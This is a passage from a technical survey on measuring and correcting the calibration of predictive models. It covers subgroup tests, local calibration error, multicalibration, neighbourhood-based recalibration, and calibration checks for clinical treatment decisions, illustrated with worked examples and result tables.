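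In simulations, this test detected miscalibrated subgroups more often than the alternatives, and tests that sorted cases only by stated risk did worst. Feng and colleagues also applied it to two real models with a tolerance of 5 points. A model that predicts hospital readmission overestimated the risk, apparently only for a small subgroup. After the stated risk, the most useful variable for finding this subgroup was how many contacts the patient had had with the hospital. A toxic-comment classifier underestimated toxicity much more widely, and the second most useful variable was whether a comment mentioned Black identities.

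The test shows whether a failure exists, but it doesn't reliably identify everyone affected. It can also miss a failure if the data set is small or none of the candidate models can predict the residuals.

### Why individual calibration cannot be verified

The smallest possible group is a single input. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) proved in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that no test can verify calibration at this scale for a deterministic forecaster, one that always gives the same forecast for the same input. Their proof concerns numerical predictions and assumes that each individual input has probability zero, so a finite data set contains each input at most once.

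Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients, no two of them alike, a 70% chance of recovery, and 700 recover. Every patient may really have had a 70% chance, or their characteristics may have made recovery certain for 700 and impossible for 300. The forecasts are exactly right in the first case and wrong for every patient in the second, but the data are the same. Distinguishing the two cases would require repeated outcomes for identical patients.

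The proof generalises this example. It starts with any population and any test that the forecaster passes with some probability, then draws one outcome for each possible input and fixes it permanently. Averaged over all the ways of fixing the outcomes, the data sets have the same distribution as before, so for at least one way of fixing them, the forecaster passes at least as often. But each input now has only one possible outcome, while the forecaster still spreads probability over a range, so it is miscalibrated at every input. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test.

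Zhao and colleagues extend the result to large groups of any kind. In the population with fixed outcomes, one can split the inputs into those whose outcome is above the forecast's median and those whose outcome is below it. At least one of these groups contains half the population or more, and its forecasts are all wrong in the same direction. No test can rule out such a group, although nobody could identify its members in advance.

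This doesn't contradict the subgroup test. Feng and colleagues look for evidence that a model fails, and a model that passes may still have errors that the data cannot reveal.

Zhao and colleagues show that a forecaster can meet a verifiable condition for individual calibration by randomising its forecasts. For a patient whose blood pressure is always 120 mmHg, it might state a median of 115 half the time and 125 the other half. The true value is then above the stated median half the time, as calibration requires. But the guarantee is lost if one averages several forecasts for the same patient, and a forecaster can also meet the condition with random forecasts too vague to be useful.

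### The local calibration error

A practical compromise is to assume that similar inputs have similar chances of a correct answer. Luo and colleagues use this assumption in their *local calibration error*, or LCE, which they compute in four steps:

1. Convert each input $x$ into a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x)$. For photographs, they used 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an existing image network, and usually condensed them to between 2 and 50.
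2. Sort all cases into 15 bins by confidence.
3. For each case $x$, give every case $x_i$ in the same bin a weight that falls with its distance from $x$:
$$k_\gamma(x, x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert_1}{d\,\gamma}\right).$$
4. Take the weighted average of confidence minus correctness, and drop its sign:
$$\mathrm{LCE}_\gamma(x) = \left|\frac{\sum_i k_\gamma(x,x_i)\,\bigl(\hat p(x_i) - c_i\bigr)}{\sum_i k_\gamma(x,x_i)}\right|,$$
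where $\hat p(x_i)$ is the confidence and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a bin contains three cases. The model answers the case of interest, which has a weight of 1, correctly with a confidence of 0.75. It answers a close neighbour, with a weight of 0.6, incorrectly with a confidence of 0.78. It answers a more distant one, with a weight of 0.4, correctly with a confidence of 0.79. Scoring a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the weighted sum of confidence minus score is −0.25 + 0.468 − 0.084 = 0.134. Dividing by the total weight of 2 gives an LCE of 0.067.

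The *bandwidth* $\gamma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. When it is very large, all cases in the bin have nearly equal weight, and the LCE becomes the ordinary gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin. Only the case itself counts when the bandwidth is very small, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97 has an LCE of 0.97 even if that confidence was justified. For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the highest LCE was 1 at small bandwidths and fell towards the largest gap in any confidence bin as the bandwidth grew. Luo and colleagues used the curve of highest LCE against bandwidth to choose values between these extremes.

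At such a bandwidth, the LCE revealed differences that the ECE had averaged away. In the classifier's best-calibrated confidence bin, the overall gap was 0.0061 but the average LCE was 0.0411. Luo and colleagues conclude that overconfident and underconfident images form separate clusters, but some of the difference may be noise. At an accuracy of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average LCE of about 0.041 if each neighbourhood effectively held 60 images. Comparing the result with that of a simulated, perfectly calibrated model would show how much of the LCE comes from miscalibration.

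Better evidence for the LCE comes from four tasks with known groups, such as predicting reoffending for people of different races. A model's highest LCE correlated at 0.57 to 0.80 with its largest calibration error in any confidence bin of any group, although the LCE was computed without the group labels. The ECE's correlation with the same error was between −0.20 and 0.10.

### The bandwidth trade-off with many classes

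Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, extend the LCE from the chosen answer to the probabilities of all classes. For a model whose predictions are close to the true class frequencies around each input, they derive an upper limit on the measured LCE with three parts:

- the model's actual local calibration error;
- a noise term, which grows when the weight is concentrated on few neighbours;
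- a bias term, which grows when distant cases receive a lot of weight.

A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias but increases the noise. The noise depends on the *effective number of neighbours*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights after scaling them to add up to 1. In the example with three cases, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the LCE of 0.067 rests on the equivalent of only 2.6 cases.

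The limit explains the trade-off but is too loose to show how much of a measured LCE is noise. With 22,500 test images in ten classes, as in Barbera and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, and 100 effective neighbours for each image, the noise term alone must be about 0.57 for the limit to hold with 95% probability. The lowest LCE they measured on that data set, averaged over the classes, was 0.0079. They say the bandwidth still needs careful tuning and suggest adapting it to the data.

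Barbera and colleagues point out that models tend to be less well calibrated in sparse regions, but these regions also have the fewest neighbours, so the LCE is noisiest where local errors are most likely.

### How the choice of features affects the result

The LCE can reveal an error only if the affected cases are close together in the chosen features. Suppose a diagnostic model is overconfident on images from one scanner and underconfident on images from another. If the features describe only the shape of the lesion, each neighbourhood mixes both scanners and the errors cancel. For tabular data, Luo and colleagues took the features from the classifier's last hidden layer. That layer may have discarded information that would separate the failures, and it cannot contain a variable that the model never received.

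Reducing the features to fewer dimensions also changes the neighbourhoods. Luo and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.2 for features reduced to three dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar cases close together, and 0.4 for features reduced to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis. The meaning of a bandwidth therefore depends on the features, and two LCE values are comparable only if they use the same features, bandwidth and test data.

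Kobalczyk and van der Schaar learn the features for the miscalibration field from the errors. This avoids choosing features by hand but requires a control for noise, such as the shuffled labels they use.

Subgroup tests depend on a similar choice, the type of model used to look for errors. When Feng and colleagues tested a logistic regression model in simulations, random forests, which combine many decision trees, usually gave the strongest evidence of miscalibration. When they tested a random forest, kernel logistic regression usually gave the strongest evidence. A second random forest was much less useful because the first had already captured most of the patterns that this method can find. An audit that uses only the type of model it is checking can therefore miss errors that another type would find.

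## Can recalibration make a model reliable locally?

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression give the same corrected confidence to all answers that have the same stated confidence. In the earlier example, the model stated 70% confidence in every answer, but its accuracy was 90% for anatomy and 50% for doses. Any single corrected confidence would therefore be wrong by at least 20 percentage points in at least one subject.

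To do better, a correction needs information about the input as well as the score. It can use groups defined in advance or compare each new case with similar held-out cases.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, and they can combine several features, such as "women over 60 with diabetes". With $f(x)$ the stated probability and $Y$ the outcome, the requirement for each group $S$ and each stated probability $v$ is

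$$\bigl|\,E[Y \mid X \in S,\ f(X) = v] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a tolerance such as 0.05. The full definition exempts a small share of each group, because some probabilities apply to too few people.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a model's probabilities, or with 0.5 for everyone, and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into levels, for example ten levels of width 0.1.
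2. For each combination of group and level that holds enough cases, compute the average residual, which is the outcome minus the stated probability.
3. If this average exceeds the tolerance in either direction, add it to every prediction in that combination. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no combination exceeds the tolerance, then give all predictions within a level their average value.

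Suppose the list contains two groups, 500 anatomy questions and 500 dosage questions, and the tolerance is 0.05. The average residual for anatomy is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, so the algorithm raises the confidence on those questions to 0.9. The average residual for dosage is −0.2, so it lowers the confidence on those questions to 0.5. On the next pass, both average residuals are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.19 after the first correction and to 0.17 after the second.

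It is easy to show that every step lowers the squared error. Suppose a step shifts $n$ of $N$ predictions by their average residual $\delta$. Their residuals add up to $n\delta$, so the mean squared error falls by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Bigl[(y_i - f_i)^2 - (y_i - f_i - \delta)^2\Bigr] = \frac{2\delta \cdot n\delta - n\delta^2}{N} = \frac{n}{N}\,\delta^2.$$

For anatomy this is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further, since every outcome lies in that range.

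The algorithm must end because each step lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score cannot fall below zero. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the smallest combination holds 1% of the cases, each step lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. A model that initially predicts 0.5 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25, so the algorithm takes at most 10,000 steps.

Repeating the corrections matters when groups overlap. Suppose the list also includes 500 long questions, 100 about anatomy and 400 about doses, and the model gets 58% of these 500 right. If the algorithm checks this group first, it lowers all 500 confidences from 0.70 to 0.58, although those for the anatomy questions should rise. Later steps still bring anatomy to 0.9 and doses to 0.5, and the Brier score again ends at 0.17.

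To correct new cases, a user needs a record of these steps. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving the updates in a list and applying them one at a time to each new prediction. This works only if the user can tell which groups a new case belongs to. If the algorithm were not given "anatomy" and "doses" as groups, and none of its other groups separated them even partly, it would leave every confidence at 0.7.

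Adding more groups to calibrate on is not always better. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone can construct a group on which an imperfect model fails, such as all the cases it gets wrong. Calibration on that group would require perfect predictions. They therefore recommend choosing groups based on features that matter for the task.

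### How many cases does a local correction need?

In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derive, the amount of data the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as much data. One reason for this steep increase is that each correction changes which cases share a score level, so the algorithm keeps checking new sets of cases on the same data and may start to fit chance patterns. Their version limits this by adding random noise to the averages.

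A simpler calculation shows when a separate correction is worthwhile. Suppose a group's true accuracy at some confidence level is $a$, and a pooled correction would leave its confidence wrong by $d$. A separate correction sets the confidence to the share of correct answers among the group's $n$ held-out cases. The expected squared error of that share is $a(1-a)/n$, so the separate correction is better on average if

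$$n > \frac{a(1-a)}{d^2}.$$

At an accuracy of 80%, a local correction needs four cases to do as well as the pooled correction when the pooled correction is off by 0.20, 64 cases when it is off by 0.05, and 400 when it is off by 0.02. With 20 separate groups and ten confidence levels in each, errors of 0.05 would require 12,800 held-out cases for local correction to do as well as pooled correction. Local correction therefore helps most when the local errors are large, and it can easily do harm when they are small.

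### When does multicalibration add little?

Good training may already remove most of these errors. If shifting the predictions for some group would lower a proper score, a flexible enough network trained on that score should have learned the shift. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. Hansen and colleagues note that the proof assumes an idealised form of training, so they tested how well the result holds in practice.

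The experiments used five tabular, two text and two image data sets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms with isotonic regression and other corrections that ignore groups. The table shows a smoothed ECE for the worst group. The "later version" is a family of algorithms by Haghtalab and colleagues that needs less data in theory. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending.

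| Model and data | No correction | Original multicalibration | Later version | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest, MEPS | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression, MEPS | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine, MEPS | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree, MEPS | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
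| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and no correction clearly improved their worst group. The next three were badly calibrated, and correction improved them a lot. Results on most of the other tabular data sets were similar, and a second choice of groups led to the same conclusions.

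On MEPS, the original algorithm gave exactly the same error with all six models, probably because the selected settings used all the training data for the correction and none for the model, which the study allowed. The algorithm then built its own predictions from scratch, with an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network.

The proof that multicalibration lowers squared error does not rule out a loss of accuracy, because it does not account for the effect of training on less data. A neural network usually fits its training data so closely that no errors remain there to correct, so the algorithm needs data that the network was not trained on. On HMDA, a data set of US mortgage applications, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data was held out for the correction, but accuracy was highest with 10%. The two settings differed in accuracy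 by about two percentage points.

HMDA was also the main exception among the tabular data sets. On HMDA, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07, even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to the models' poorer initial calibration on a harder task.

The original algorithm helped more on text and images, where more data were available. It lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a network that detects cancer in tissue images, that error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But for detecting toxic comments, isotonic regression did better without using any groups. If a model is overconfident in every group, applying the same correction to all of them can fix much of the problem. A large error in the worst group therefore does not show that a local correction is necessary.

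Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports an experiment on US census data in which isotonic regression lowered a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but augmenting the model with logistic regression raised it to 0.115. By contrast, in language models that had errors in opposite directions at the same confidence, the corrections by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar and by Fedorova and colleagues improved on corrections that ignored local errors.

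### Local recalibration from similar cases

Neighbourhood methods do not need a list of groups. The starting point is *LoRe*, short for local recalibration, by Luo and colleagues. It uses the same features and weights as their local calibration error. For a new case $x$, LoRe takes the held-out cases in the same confidence bin and replaces the confidence with their weighted accuracy:

$$\hat p'(x) = \frac{\sum_i k_\gamma(x, x_i)\, c_i}{\sum_i k_\gamma(x, x_i)},$$

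where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose three held-out cases share the bin. The model answered the two with weights 0.9 and 0.5 correctly and the one with weight 0.6 incorrectly. The new confidence is 1.4/2.0 = 0.7. With a very large bandwidth $\gamma$, all weights are equal and LoRe becomes histogram binning. With a very small one, it copies the result of the nearest case.

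Luo and colleagues tested LoRe on four tasks with known groups, but LoRe did not use the groups. The table covers two of the tasks. One is predicting whether a US neighbourhood has a high crime rate, with neighbourhoods grouped by most common race. The other is predicting hair colour from photographs, with groups based on hair type. The local error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any group.

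| Correction | Crime: local error | Crime: ECE | Hair colour: local error | Hair colour: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.151 | 0.407 | 0.018 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.521 | 0.049 | 0.532 | 0.020 |
| Histogram binning | 0.515 | 0.033 | 0.218 | 0.025 |
| Separate temperature per group | 0.423 | not given | 0.673 | not given |
| LoRe | 0.351 | 0.035 | 0.165 | 0.028 |

For hair colour, LoRe reduced the local error by more than half but increased the ECE from 0.018 to 0.028. The predictions still improved overall, with the Brier score falling from 0.641 to 0.613. ImageNet, with 25,000 held-out photographs available, had no such trade-off, and LoRe lowered the ECE from 0.037 to 0.007, the lowest of any method.

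Over the four tasks, LoRe reduced the local error by 50% on average, and its error was 24% lower than that of the best correction without local information. These figures are uncertain because the largest gap in any bin of any group may depend on a handful of cases, and the crime test set has only 500 neighbourhoods. The isotonic regression used for comparison also had an ECE above 0.30 on the two small data sets, which is so high that its implementation may have been faulty.

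### Combining local and global corrections

LoRe discards the original confidence within each bin and relies entirely on the neighbours. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (Wang, Yu and Ming, 2026) tests this choice in a simulation with known true probabilities, comparing a network's own probabilities with the class frequencies among the 50 nearest held-out cases. The table gives each estimate's average distance from the true probability.

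| Test cases | Network | Nearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| True probability between 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| All | 0.094 | 0.106 |

Estimates from 50 neighbours were slightly better than the network's probabilities for uncertain cases but worse overall. Training had separated the two classes more widely in the training data than in new data, so the network's probabilities were less reliable near the boundary between them.

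Their method, called LAPE, therefore blends the two:

1. Apply an ordinary correction, such as temperature scaling, to the new case.
2. Find its $m$ nearest held-out cases in the network's feature space and compute the frequency of each class among them.
3. Take a weighted average of the corrected probabilities and these frequencies, with weight $w$ on the frequencies.
4. Choose $m$ and $w$ separately for each new case. To compare the options, predict each nearby held-out case from the others and see which option gives the best log-likelihood.

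If the corrected probability is 0.7, the local frequency is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.5, the result is 0.6. If the neighbours do not improve the estimate, $w$ can be zero, which leaves the global correction unchanged.

Both corrections use the same held-out data, which could cause overfitting, so the researchers divide the data into parts and correct each part with a temperature fitted on the others. They report that LAPE improved several existing corrections on tabular and image data. The neighbourhoods are still small, with $m$ between 10 and 50 for 10,000 held-out cases.

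Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, use larger neighbourhoods that stay fixed. They describe each input by the model's internal features or, for models made of decision trees, by the branches it falls into. They then sort the inputs into clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm. Each cluster gets its own correction curve, with a penalty for departing from the global curve, so its curve differs much only when the evidence is strong. They correct the prediction for a new case with a mixture of the curves, giving more weight to those of nearby clusters.

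This takes less computation than LoRe because the method compares a new case with a few cluster centres rather than with all the held-out cases. A user can also inspect the clusters to see what kind of patient or customer each one contains. On six tabular data sets and several collections of images and text, clustered calibration matched or improved on strong global corrections in log-likelihood and Brier score, without lowering accuracy. The worse predictions sometimes had the better ECE, as with methods A and B in the earlier example.

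The gains were largest and most consistent on tabular data, where Hansen and colleagues saw the least benefit from multicalibration. The two findings are compatible because Lavi and colleagues measured the average quality of all predictions, while Hansen and colleagues measured the calibration error of the worst named group. Clusters can also follow patterns unrelated to age, sex or race. A better average score does not guarantee that the correction helped in every cluster.

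### Changing the neighbourhoods themselves

All of these neighbourhood methods will mix anatomy and dosage questions if the features place them side by side. The *LoCal Nets* of Barbera and colleagues therefore learn new features as part of the correction. A small network takes the original network's features and produces a shorter list of features and new class probabilities. Training pushes each input's probabilities towards the class frequencies among nearby inputs.

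It compares the two using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The neighbourhoods come from the new features, so the network can also move inputs closer together or further apart to make the frequencies around them more informative.

For a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, LoCal Nets reduced the average local calibration error by about 36% and the maximum by about 64%. Barbera and colleagues describe the results on global measures as competitive with other methods, so the main advantage is local. Part of that advantage is expected, because LoCal Nets are trained to match the class frequency near each input, which is also what the local calibration error measures.

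Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, intervene earlier, while the main network is still learning. Their method, NeSCal, has four steps:

1. Train the network normally for a while, until its features are meaningful.
2. Link each training case to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space.
3. Continue training with an added penalty for giving linked cases different class probabilities. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that LoCal Nets use.
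4. Gradually weaken the penalty over the rest of the training.

Smoothing can remove calibration errors or create them. Suppose two neighbours both have an 80% chance of a correct answer, and the network's confidence is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. Averaging gives 0.8 for both, which is right. If the confidence is 0.9 for both, averaging leaves both too high. But if the true chances are 90% and 50% and the network's confidences match them, averaging gives 0.7 for both and recreates the anatomy and dosage problem.

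Horowitz and Gal prove the general condition. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the true chances of a correct answer for two neighbours with the same predicted class, and let $e_i$ and $e_j$ be their calibration errors, confidence minus true chance. Averaging the two predictions reduces the expected squared calibration error only if

$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < E\bigl[(e_i - e_j)^2\bigr].$$

The neighbours' errors must therefore differ by more than their true probabilities do. An error that both share, such as general overconfidence, does not change.

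The experimental results are consistent with this. Across 11 combinations of network and data set, covering images, text and tables, NeSCal had a better log-likelihood than ordinary training in all 11 and a better Brier score in ten. Its ECE was less competitive, as expected if general overconfidence remained. Temperature scaling can correct that overconfidence, and after scaling NeSCal had the best log-likelihood of all the training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. Gains on text were smaller. The main measures are all global, so they do not show how much local calibration improved.

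### Scaling numerical uncertainties bin by bin

*Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) tested a local version of temperature scaling for numerical predictions. This method sorts held-out predictions into bins and multiplies all the uncertainties in a bin by the square root of their mean $Z^2$. A mean of 0.31, the value for all the held-out molecules together, indicates that the uncertainties are too large and gives a factor of 0.56. Predictions can be binned by stated uncertainty to improve consistency or by an input feature to improve adaptivity.

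Pernot used the atomisation energies from earlier sections, before their recalibration. He fitted the factors on 10,000 molecules and tested them on 13,885 others. To measure the remaining error, he divided the test molecules into 100 bins and averaged $|\ln\langle Z^2\rangle|$ over the bins. This quantity is zero in a bin where the mean of $Z^2$ is 1. The last column gives the same quantity for all molecules pooled.

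| Correction | Error by uncertainty (consistency) | Error by mass (adaptivity) | Error by heteroatoms (adaptivity) | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 40 bins by uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 80 bins by mass | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 400 bins by uncertainty and mass | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
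| Simulated perfect uncertainties | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

All the corrections helped greatly, mostly by fixing average calibration. Scaling by uncertainty was about as good as isotonic regression for consistency and no better for adaptivity. Mass is only weakly related to the stated uncertainty, so molecules of different masses have a similar mix of uncertainties and get about the same correction on average.

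Scaling by mass did not even calibrate the uncertainties well by mass on new molecules. With 80 bins, the error by mass was 0.14 on the molecules used to fit the factors but 0.40 on new ones, which was worse than after isotonic regression. Overfitting explains part of this, since each factor was fitted to only 125 molecules, but probably not all of it, because the error on new molecules was still 0.35 with 20 bins of 500 molecules each.

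Using uncertainty and mass together gave the best adaptivity, but consistency got worse and the pooled error rose to 0.17. Each of the 400 factors was fitted on about 25 molecules. Even if errors follow a bell curve, a factor fitted on $n$ cases gives new cases an expected mean $Z^2$ of $n/(n-2)$, or 1.09 for 25 cases. The uncertainties are therefore slightly too small on average, and the effect is stronger when large errors are more common than a bell curve implies.

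Pernot concludes that simple corrections after training are unlikely to achieve both consistency and adaptivity, and suggests building these goals into the training. His evidence comes from one data set and from coarse descriptions of each molecule, namely its mass and its share of heteroatoms. A further test using the numbers of oxygen and nitrogen atoms did no better overall. Local corrections might work better with features that predict the errors more closely.

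## Which scale matters when a prediction informs a high-stakes decision?

Suppose a missed case of some disease does 9 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment does 1. For a patient with risk $q$, the expected harm is $1-q$ with treatment and $9q$ without it. Treatment is worthwhile when $9q > 1-q$, or when the risk is above 10%.

Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk of disease for everyone in two equally large groups, but the true risks are 4% in the first group and 12% in the second. The model is calibrated by predicted risk, because 8% of the people given that prediction have the disease. If the threshold for treatment is above 8%, a doctor who follows the model treats nobody in either group.

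| Cost per 100 people | Leave untreated | Treat |
|---|---|---|
| First group (4% risk) | 36 | 96 |
| Second group (12% risk) | 108 | 88 |
| Both groups, averaged | 72 | 92 |

Treating nobody is right for the first group but wrong for the second, where it leads to a loss of 108 units per 100 people, compared with 88 for treating everyone. A model that predicted 4% for the first group and 12% for the second would reduce the average loss from 72 to 62 units per 100 people.

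### What calibration by stated risk guarantees

The doctor could not have made a better decision from the 8% alone. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved that no rule based only on the stated risk has a lower expected cost than comparing the calibrated risk with the threshold. Here, a doctor using only the stated risk can treat everyone, nobody or a random share of patients, and treating nobody has the lowest expected cost.

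*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees of perfect calibration. The first, "no surprises", is that the doctor's average loss will match the 9 × 0.08 = 0.72 units per person she expects. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of responding to the stated risks would have led to a lower average loss. Both hold for any losses, so doctors with different thresholds can use the same model. The paper also shows that, given enough data, isotonic regression does nearly as well for all these doctors at once as the best non-decreasing correction chosen for each doctor.

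An even weaker condition, *decision calibration*, can justify acting on a forecast. It requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases that get each recommended action, here treatment or no treatment. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), acting as if such forecasts were true gives the best result in the worst case consistent with them.

All these guarantees are averages over everyone with the same stated risk or recommended action, so they do not protect the second group. That group's loss comes from grouping loss, the variance of the true risk among people with the same stated risk. But grouping loss doesn't always lead to worse decisions, because an error matters for a treatment decision only if it puts a person on the wrong side of the threshold. In the example, the grouping loss is 0.04² = 0.0016. It would be the same if a fifth of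 the people had no risk and the rest had a risk of exactly 10%, but treating nobody would then be as good as any other choice. Miscalibration can be harmless for the same reason. If the model states 30% and the true risk is 40%, the doctor treats the patient either way.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate separately how much miscalibration and grouping loss worsen decisions. If miscalibration causes most of the harm, recalibration is an easy remedy. Otherwise the model needs further training or a correction that uses the inputs. In tests on language data, their estimates identified the cases where further training was worthwhile.

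### The calibration hierarchy for clinical risk models

Medical statisticians have their own names for the scales at which calibration is assessed. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) describes four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | What a model can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated risk equals the share of patients who have the event | It may state the same risk for everyone |
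| Weak | Stated risks are also not too extreme or too moderate in general | Risks in one part of the range, such as the middle |
| Moderate | At every stated risk, that share of patients has the event | Groups with the same stated risk but different true risks |
| Strong | The stated risk is right for every combination of the model's inputs | Differences due to variables outside the model |

Researchers check weak calibration by fitting a line that relates the log-odds of the event to the predicted log-odds. The intercept should be 0 and the slope 1. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to a true 25%. A logistic regression model always passes this check on the data used to fit it, so the result is informative only on new data.

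Moderate calibration is the usual definition of calibration by stated risk. Strong calibration is individual calibration for the inputs the model uses. Van Calster and colleagues consider it desirable but unrealistic. The model would need the right formula, including every nonlinear effect and interaction between inputs, as well as exact coefficients and inputs without troublesome measurement error.

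Van Calster and colleagues ran a simulation with four inputs that each had three possible values, for 81 combinations. They fitted the correct formula to 10,000 simulated patients and tested it on 10,000 more, but the event rates in the 81 combinations still did not match the predicted risks. Part of the mismatch was chance, since each combination had only about 123 test patients on average. With 10 million patients in each set, the match was nearly perfect. They also warn that aiming for strong calibration, meaning a match in every combination, encourages overly complex models that fit chance patterns in the data.

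They recommend aiming for moderate calibration because it prevents a certain kind of harm. They measure the value of decisions by *net benefit*. With $t$ the risk threshold for treatment, $n$ the number of patients, and TP and FP the numbers of treated patients with and without the disease,

$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{n} - \frac{\mathrm{FP}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

In the treatment example, the net benefit is 0 for treating nobody, −0.022 for treating everyone and +0.011 for treating only the second group. Van Calster and colleagues proved that the expected net benefit of a moderately calibrated model is never below that of treating everyone or treating nobody. Weak calibration doesn't guarantee this. In their simulations, the true model had a higher net benefit than a moderately calibrated one, so strong calibration would still improve decisions if it were achievable.

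The guarantee also fails within subgroups. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a treatment threshold of 50%.

| | Stated risk 80%, treated | Stated risk 20%, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 men, true risk 40% | 40 men, true risk 10% |
| Women | 40 women, true risk 90% | 10 women, true risk 60% |

The model is moderately calibrated. At this threshold both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the model leads to 20 mistakes on average, compared with 50 for treating everyone or nobody. But 10 of those mistakes are among the men and 10 among the women, and treating none of the men and all of the women, without using the model, would reduce the number to 8 in each group.

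Hoessly shows that two event rates are enough to detect this. A model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the people it selects for treatment is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the people it doesn't select is below the threshold. A hospital can compute both rates for each group of patients, which takes less data than estimating a full calibration curve for each group.

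### Matching the check to the use

Which check a model needs depends on how people will use its predictions.

| Use | Check needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Planning capacity | Expected against actual number of cases, for each site that plans separately | The same comparison over all sites |
| Sending low-confidence cases to a human | Confidence against accuracy for each kind of case, especially near the cut-off | A low overall ECE |
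| Deciding for one patient | Event rates above and below the treatment threshold, in groups a doctor can identify in advance | Calibration by stated risk over all patients |
| Mapping a region | Errors at randomly chosen places within that region | Average error over a worldwide test set |

A hospital planning capacity only needs to predict the total number of cases correctly. If 500 people from each group in the treatment example attend the same hospital, it expects 80 cases and gets 20 + 60 = 80, so the errors for the two groups cancel harmlessly. If each group attends its own clinic, both clinics prepare for 40 cases, but one gets 20 and the other gets 60.

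Deciding which cases to send to a human requires comparing the model's accuracy with the human's. The earlier model states 70% confidence in every answer but is right on 90% of anatomy questions and 50% of dosage questions. Suppose a pharmacist would answer 80% of either kind correctly. Based on the stated confidence, she should answer everything, for an accuracy of 80%. If confidence were calibrated for each subject, she would answer only the dosage questions, and overall accuracy would rise to 85% with half the work. If she has time for a fixed number of questions, only the order of the confidences matters, so a recalibration that preserves the order would not change which ones she gets.

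Individual calibration would be ideal for a single patient, but nobody can verify it. Bench and colleagues prioritize reliability at small scales, as long as the predictions stay accurate, because doctors often base a diagnosis on one or a few measurements. The practical substitute is to check calibration within groups that the patient belongs to, but a model that passes can still give an arbitrary answer for one person.

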